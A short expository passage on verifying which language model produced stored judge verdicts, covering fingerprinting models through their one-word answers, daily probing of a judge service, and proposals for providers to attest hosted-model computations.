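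Other methods work only while the model is still available. Models asked for a random number give some numbers more often than others, and *One Token Is Enough* uses such one-word answers to identify the model. A team could ask its judge the same questions each day of a run and store the answers for later comparison. The answers would be evidence about the service on that day, not about any single verdict.

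An outsider can check much less when the model is closed, because only the company can run the weights. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that many proposed checks need access that hosted services don't give. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that providers support checks on their computations without revealing the model. *AEX* proposes attaching evidence to each response that ties it to the request. This evidence would show if a team had edited its stored replies, but wouldn't by itself prove which weights produced them. Until providers adopt such measures, outsiders must rely on the provider to confirm which closed model produced a stored verdict.
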